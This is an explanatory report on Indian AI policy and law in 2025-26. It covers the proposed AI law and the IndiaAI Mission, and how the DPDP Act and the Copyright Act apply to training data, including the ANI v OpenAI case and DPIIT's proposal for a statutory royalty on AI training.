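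Nadkarni thought Vaishnaw's remark seemed to contradict the government's earlier position, and suggested that the new provisions might form part of a revised IT Act. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because the drafting committee had ruled out a law only on its "current assessment of risks", and its action plan included new laws in the long term. The remark was surprising because it came only seven months after the guidelines.

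On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. He said it would focus on safety, and named deepfakes as a particular danger, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He also said legislation alone could not govern AI and called for a "techno-legal solution", which builds legal requirements into the technology itself. One Indian example is a system that releases personal data only when it receives a digital token proving the person's consent.

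Such a system can make some violations impossible, which is better than punishing them later. But the drafting committee conceded that such consent technology does little to control what a model does after training. The Centre for Internet and Society raised a different concern, citing a land records project in Andhra Pradesh that used blockchain, a shared digital ledger, and had weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people.

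EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported that Vaishnaw repeated on 23 October that the risks of AI now justified a law. The consultation paper did not appear on time, and on 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to recent advances in AI. The guidelines therefore remain the government's general policy on AI, and companies still don't know which of their voluntary commitments a law might make compulsory.

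### The IndiaAI Mission

The government also influences AI by funding it. The IndiaAI Mission began in March 2024 with a five-year budget of about Rs 10,300 crore ($1.3 billion; a crore is ten million). Its seven pillars are computing power, foundation models, datasets, applications, skills, finance for start-ups, and safe and trusted AI, which includes the AI Safety Institute.

The mission's most visible result is subsidised access for start-ups and researchers to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. The number of GPUs available rose from about 38,000 in August 2025 to 58,000 by February 2026. By August 2025, the mission's data platform, AIKosh, held 1,500 datasets and 217 models, and 30 applications had reached the prototype stage.

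The mission chose four start-ups in its first round of funding for Indian foundation models. It offered to cover up to 25% of their computing costs, with 40% of the support as grants and 60% as equity. A start-up with a computing bill of Rs 100 crore could get Rs 25 crore, of which Rs 10 crore would be a grant and Rs 15 crore would buy the state a stake in the company.

Ikigai Law discussed the mission in its March 2026 newsletter, posted under Ayush Menon's name. The firm was impressed by two sets of models shown that February. Sarvam AI had used computers in India to train models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns. BharatGen had built a 17-billion-parameter model that handles text, speech and images in 22 Indian languages. The firm called this "real investment" but noted that the government had cut the mission's budget, which raised doubts about whether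 public funding would last. It wanted sustained funding and more research capacity.

### The February 2026 summit

Both developers presented their models at the India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February. It was the first summit in the international series to take place in the Global South. At least 89 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. The first summit's declaration, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, had about 28 signatories.

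The firm's newsletter praised India for bringing in so many countries. But the declaration is not binding, and governments sign more readily when they commit to little. AI companies voluntarily pledged to share anonymised findings on how people use AI and to improve testing in under-represented languages, though neither pledge would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

Ikigai Law accepted that voluntary outcomes may not last, but argued that India had planned for this by creating standing forums and a shared collection of safety tools. It reported complaints from Amnesty International, Mozilla and others that civil society and workers had little say in high-level discussions, as well as criticism that large corporations dominated the event.

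The firm was more worried about dependence on foreign technology. Google promised $15 billion over five years, and two Indian conglomerates promised more, with $110 billion from Reliance and $100 billion from Adani. Reliance's pledge alone was about 85 times the mission's original budget. Yet the most advanced chips and models still come from abroad, and a robot dog exhibited as an Indian creation turned out to be Chinese. The firm warned that Indian users could face rising prices and find it hard to switch suppliers.

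## Personal data and copyrighted works in AI training

The IndiaAI Mission supplies chips and some datasets, but developers of language models collect much of their training text from the web. Mandal and Rishikaa (2025) point out in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* that such text often contains personal information. Much of it is also under copyright, so developers have to deal with both the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (DPDP Act) and the Copyright Act, 1957, neither of which mentions AI training.

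### When the DPDP Act applies

The main duties in the DPDP Act do not bind anyone yet. According to *DPDP Act And AI* (Chauhan, 2026), MeitY notified the detailed rules on 13 November 2025, and companies must comply with the substantive obligations from 13 May 2027. That date starts the last of the three phases described in *Building AI strategies according to India’s new data framework* (Kazia and Kittane, 2026). Until then, companies work under older data rules, which a 2024 Chambers guide calls light-touch. However, storing personal data counts as processing it, so a developer that scrapes a dataset in 2026 and still has it in May 2027 will need a legal ground for keeping it.

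The Act allows personal data to be processed either with consent or for one of a closed list of "legitimate uses". Consent must be informed and specific to a stated purpose, so a hospital that collected scans to treat patients cannot assume that those patients also agreed to the training of a diagnostic model. The legitimate uses include paying state benefits, handling medical emergencies and managing employees. They also cover data that a person volunteers for a stated purpose without objecting to its use. The list has no equivalent of the European "legitimate interests" ground, which sometimes lets a company process data without consent if its reasons outweigh the person's interests.

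Nikhil Narendran, a partner at Trilegal, nevertheless disputes that the Act relies too heavily on consent. In the podcast *Data, AI, and the Laws Trying to Keep Up* (Singh and Narendran, 2026), he points to the Act's exemptions and its grounds other than consent. Two of the exemptions matter most for training.

Section 3(c)(ii) of the Act excludes personal data that the person concerned has made public, or that someone else had a legal duty to publish. Parliamentary debates, court records and people's own social media posts could therefore fall outside the Act, according to IAPP's *Scraping public data in India*. But the government has told parliament that companies scraping public data must still comply with the Act, including its consent requirements. A minister's answer cannot amend a statute, so a court would probably start from the exclusion as written, though companies would still prefer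 not to have to test this in court. The industry body IAMAI told MeitY that ambiguities in the Act could significantly hamper AI development, as Gupta (2025) reported in *IAMAI flags data protection hurdles for AI companies*.

The Act also exempts processing necessary for research, archiving or statistics, provided that the data isn't used to make a decision about a particular person and the processing follows standards set in the rules. The Act doesn't define research or confine it to universities, so a company training a model to detect disease could argue that it qualifies. A lender that runs applicants' records through a model to decide on their loans couldn't argue this, because it is using the data to make decisions about particular people.

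### A public profile and a colleague's post

Suppose a start-up in Bengaluru scrapes the web in June 2027 to train a chatbot. It copies the profile of Asha, an engineer, from a networking site that anyone can read. She wrote the profile herself and listed her employer, city and degrees. On the wording of section 3(c)(ii), the start-up does not need her consent. The Act gives a similar example of a woman who reveals personal data while blogging her views.

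The start-up also copies a public post in which a former colleague writes that Asha took three months off work with depression. Asha did not publish this, and no law required the colleague to do so, so the start-up needs her consent or a legitimate use. It has no practical way to ask her, and none of the listed uses seems to fit. But the colleague's own name and opinions in the same post fall within the exclusion because he made them public himself.

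The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva advises companies to check what information they process rather than assume that a dataset is exempt because it is public. This is good advice but hard to follow with billions of pages, because the scraper would have to work out who wrote each page and whom it describes. The start-up could filter out health information and the names of people other than the author, or try to rely on the research exemption.

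If the start-up ignores the problem, the Data Protection Board can fine it up to Rs 50 crore, but the money goes to the state, not Asha. She would also have to discover that the post was in the training data, which is unlikely unless the chatbot repeats it. Narendran also doubts that the Act can deter large-scale misuse.

Asha would have more control over data she had agreed to share. She could ask the company to correct or erase it, and the Chambers guide concluded that the company would then have to correct or erase AI output about her as well. Deleting her record from a dataset is simple, but a model already trained on the record may still repeat what it contained.

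### What Chaudhari and the firm have said about data protection

Legal 500 notes Chaudhari's long experience with cross-border data protection, but she has made no known public statement on how the Act applies to AI.

The firm's fullest treatment of the subject is a joint work, GIZ's *Handbook on Data Protection and Privacy for Developers of Artificial Intelligence*, launched in January 2026. The 117-page handbook is mainly for early-stage start-ups. It covers the choice of data sources, consent notices, legitimate uses and individuals' rights, and includes a checklist for developers. Five case studies describe Indian projects, including a tuberculosis tool called Cough Against TB.

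In its article on the launch, Ikigai Law wrote that many developers find compliance "abstract, fragmented, and difficult to operationalise". It gave the example of healthcare teams, which often accept a slightly less accurate model to use less personal data. This trade-off is easy to defend for an appointment-booking tool, but a less accurate screening tool may miss patients who have the disease, so a team would need to measure the loss of accuracy before accepting it.

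Founders at the firm's March 2024 roundtable were more worried about cost. According to Ikigai Law, they cited the duty to appoint a data protection officer as "a huge cost centre". Their complaint overstates what the Act demands, because only a "significant data fiduciary" must appoint one. This is a company the government designates based on factors such as the volume and sensitivity of its data. Other companies must publish contact details for someone who can answer questions. The government can also exempt start-ups from several duties, including the duty to appoint an officer. Most small AI companies will probably never need one, though a company that handles medical records for millions of people might.

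The speakers who wanted risk-based rules argued that AI harms were easier to identify and classify than harms to users in data protection. In the example of Asha, a chatbot that reveals her illness causes both kinds of harm, which suggests that they overlap.

### Why training may infringe copyright

The start-up may be free to use Asha's profile under the DPDP Act, but she probably still owns the copyright in what she wrote. Section 14 of the Copyright Act gives owners the exclusive right to reproduce and store their works, and anyone else who does so without permission infringes copyright under section 51. A developer downloads a work, stores it in a dataset and makes further temporary copies during training. Developers reply that the model only extracts patterns, such as which words tend to follow others, and that copyright does not protect these. Even if they are right about the finished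 model, they copied whole works to build it.

AI developers' main defence to copyright claims in India is fair dealing. Section 52 of the Copyright Act lists permitted purposes, such as private use, research, criticism and review, and a developer has to show that training fits one of them. American law has a more flexible "fair use" test that courts can apply to any purpose. Chaudhari called for an open-ended exception in 2014, but India does not have one.

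### ANI v OpenAI

Asian News International (ANI), a news agency, sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024. It alleged that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on ANI's reports without permission, that the chatbot could reproduce parts of them, and that it had sometimes attributed invented statements to ANI. The agency asked for an interim injunction to stop OpenAI from storing or using its content until the case ended.

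Justice Amit Bansal refused on 24 July 2026. He held provisionally that storing ANI's reports for training was fair dealing under section 52(1)(a), which covers "private or personal use, including research". He found that the answers ChatGPT writes using retrieved documents were not substantially similar to ANI's reports. He also saw no initial evidence that the model had memorised the reports, according to a law firm's summary published by Chambers.

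Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the judge also said it would be "economically unviable" to develop a language model if training required licences from multiple sources. The judge added that an injunction would harm Indian developers and ChatGPT's millions of Indian users.

ANI appealed, arguing that section 52 contains specific exceptions and that an exception for private use and research does not permit large-scale commercial exploitation. In the latest known order, on 15 September, two judges of the same court told OpenAI to respond and listed the case for 5 December, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

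ANI has the stronger argument on the wording. "Including research" most naturally describes research as a kind of private or personal use, which is very different from a company selling subscriptions to millions of people. A judge can properly consider the cost of licences and the interests of users when deciding on a temporary order, but these are less relevant to what section 52 means, which the court must still settle at trial.

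OpenAI is also challenging part of the ruling, although it won in July. Justice Bansal held that Indian courts could hear the case even though OpenAI's servers are abroad, and that Indian copyright law applied because OpenAI had accessed the content from India. In a filing of 21 November, OpenAI replied that merely accessing content is not infringement and that Indian law does not cover training on foreign servers, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026). ANI says the training begins when OpenAI takes content from ANI's website in India. If OpenAI wins on this point, Indian publishers may be unable to challenge overseas training in Indian courts, regardless of how those courts interpret fair dealing.

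### The DPIIT working paper

The government was meanwhile working on a different answer. In April 2025 the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which is responsible for copyright policy, formed a committee of officials, lawyers, academics and NASSCOM representatives. The AI governance guidelines also raised the copyright question, but the committee examined it in detail. It decided not to wait for a final judgment in the ANI case. On 8 December 2025 it published the first part of DPIIT's *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* (2025), which deals with training and leaves the ownership of AI output for a second part.

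The committee did not rule on whether training already infringes copyright, which it thought depended on the facts of each case. It considered fair dealing too uncertain a basis for an industry, because a developer would learn whether the defence worked only after someone had sued. Most technology companies it consulted wanted a general exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Ikigai Law's *Exploring The DPIIT's Working Paper On Generative AI And Copyright* (2025), an unsigned article, sets out why the committee turned down this and the other familiar models:

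| Model | How it would work | The committee's objection |
|---|---|---|
| General exception | Developers copy without permission or payment | Creators lose both control and income |
| Exception with an opt-out | Developers copy unless the owner objects | Owners carry the burden, and gaps in the data make models worse |
| Voluntary licences | Each developer negotiates with each owner | There are too many owners, and start-ups can't afford the negotiations |
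| Collective licences | A society negotiates for many owners | The society can refuse or demand excessive royalties |
| Traditional statutory licence | The law grants permission in return for payment | The administration is too heavy at the scale of AI |

The committee proposed a modified statutory licence, which it called a hybrid model. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and owners could not refuse. In return, developers would pay royalties to a new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT). Its members would be copyright societies and similar organisations, one for each class of work.

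A government-appointed committee would set the royalty as a percentage of the global gross revenue from the AI system and revise it every three years. Courts could review the rate. Developers would start paying once they commercialised their systems. The scheme would apply retroactively, so a company that trained its model before the law changed would also have to pay.

Each developer would give CRCAT a summary of its training data, and CRCAT would divide the money among classes of work according to their share of that data. The member societies would then pay owners who had registered their works, including non-members. If a class of work had no society, CRCAT would hold its share for up to three years and then transfer it to a welfare fund.

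A developer might claim that it owed nothing because it had used only its own data. If a rights holder sued for royalties, the court would presume that the rights holder was right unless the developer proved otherwise. The rule makes sense because only the developer knows what it used. But a small company that kept poor records could lose even if it had copied nothing.

### What a developer would pay

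The committee left the rate open, so the 2% in this example is invented, as are the other figures. Suppose a company earns Rs 500 crore worldwide from a chatbot:

Rs 500 crore × 2% = Rs 10 crore

If literary works made up 60% of the copyrighted training material, the society for literary works would receive Rs 6 crore. An equal split among 12,000 registered owners would give each of them Rs 5,000. The society could instead pay more for works it considered more valuable.

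The choice of revenue base matters as much as the rate. If only Rs 50 crore of the company's revenue came from India, the Rs 10 crore royalty would equal a fifth of its Indian revenue. Because the royalty applies to gross revenue, the company would owe the same amount even if it had spent Rs 600 crore and made a loss. Many AI start-ups lose money for years, so a charge on revenue would hurt them more than a charge on profit. A charge on revenue is also much harder to avoid through accounting.

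### Ikigai Law's judgement

Most of the firm's article summarises the committee's reasoning, including the committee's view that statutory licensing is the most effective framework. In a short assessment at the end, the firm wrote that developers would gain legal certainty and access to data without asking permission, but would have to pay a share of their revenue. Creators would gain a guaranteed income but lose the right to withhold their work. The firm thought the proposal could reduce litigation and help start-ups compete, and that the payments would affect every commercial AI business. It did not recommend that the government adopt or reject the plan.

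The article describes the bargain fairly, but "guaranteed" is too strong a word for what creators get, because an author who never registers gets nothing and a registered author might receive very little, as the example shows. The article also lists NASSCOM as a committee member without mentioning that it dissented.

### Objections and the proposal in 2026

In its dissent of August 2025, NASSCOM asked for an exception that would cover both commercial and non-commercial training. Owners could reserve freely accessible material through a machine-readable notice, and other material by contract. The proposal was more generous to creators than the general exception most technology companies wanted, but developers could still have used unreserved works without paying.

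The committee answered that small creators might not know how to opt out and could not check whether developers had complied. But these creators might also not know that they had to register for royalties. The committee also thought that an opt-out would require full disclosure of training data, which could burden developers too heavily. Its own scheme requires only a summary of the data, but the division of royalties depends on that summary being accurate.

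Representatives of the content industry unanimously asked for voluntary licences. A newspaper might refuse to license its archive because a chatbot that summarises its reporting could take away its readers, and a royalty set by a government committee may not make up for the loss. The committee's point about the number of owners is convincing for millions of individual authors but weaker for large publishers, which can negotiate for themselves and would lose the ability to do so.

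The committee first asked for comments by 7 January 2026, but the consultation ran until 6 February, according to Khaitan & Co (2026). The plan was still a proposal when Justice Bansal ruled in July, and Chambers said the committee was reviewing the issue.

His ruling weakened developers' incentive to agree to pay a royalty for permission, since they have little reason to do so if training is already fair dealing. But his economic argument concerned licences from many sources, whereas the committee had proposed a single licence, so the ruling is not an argument against the committee's plan.

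If OpenAI's appeal leads to a ruling that Indian copyright law does not cover training abroad, a licence for training would bind developers that train in India, such as Sarvam AI, but might not bind their larger foreign competitors. Parliament could avoid this by making the royalty a condition of selling an AI system in India, wherever the developer trained it.
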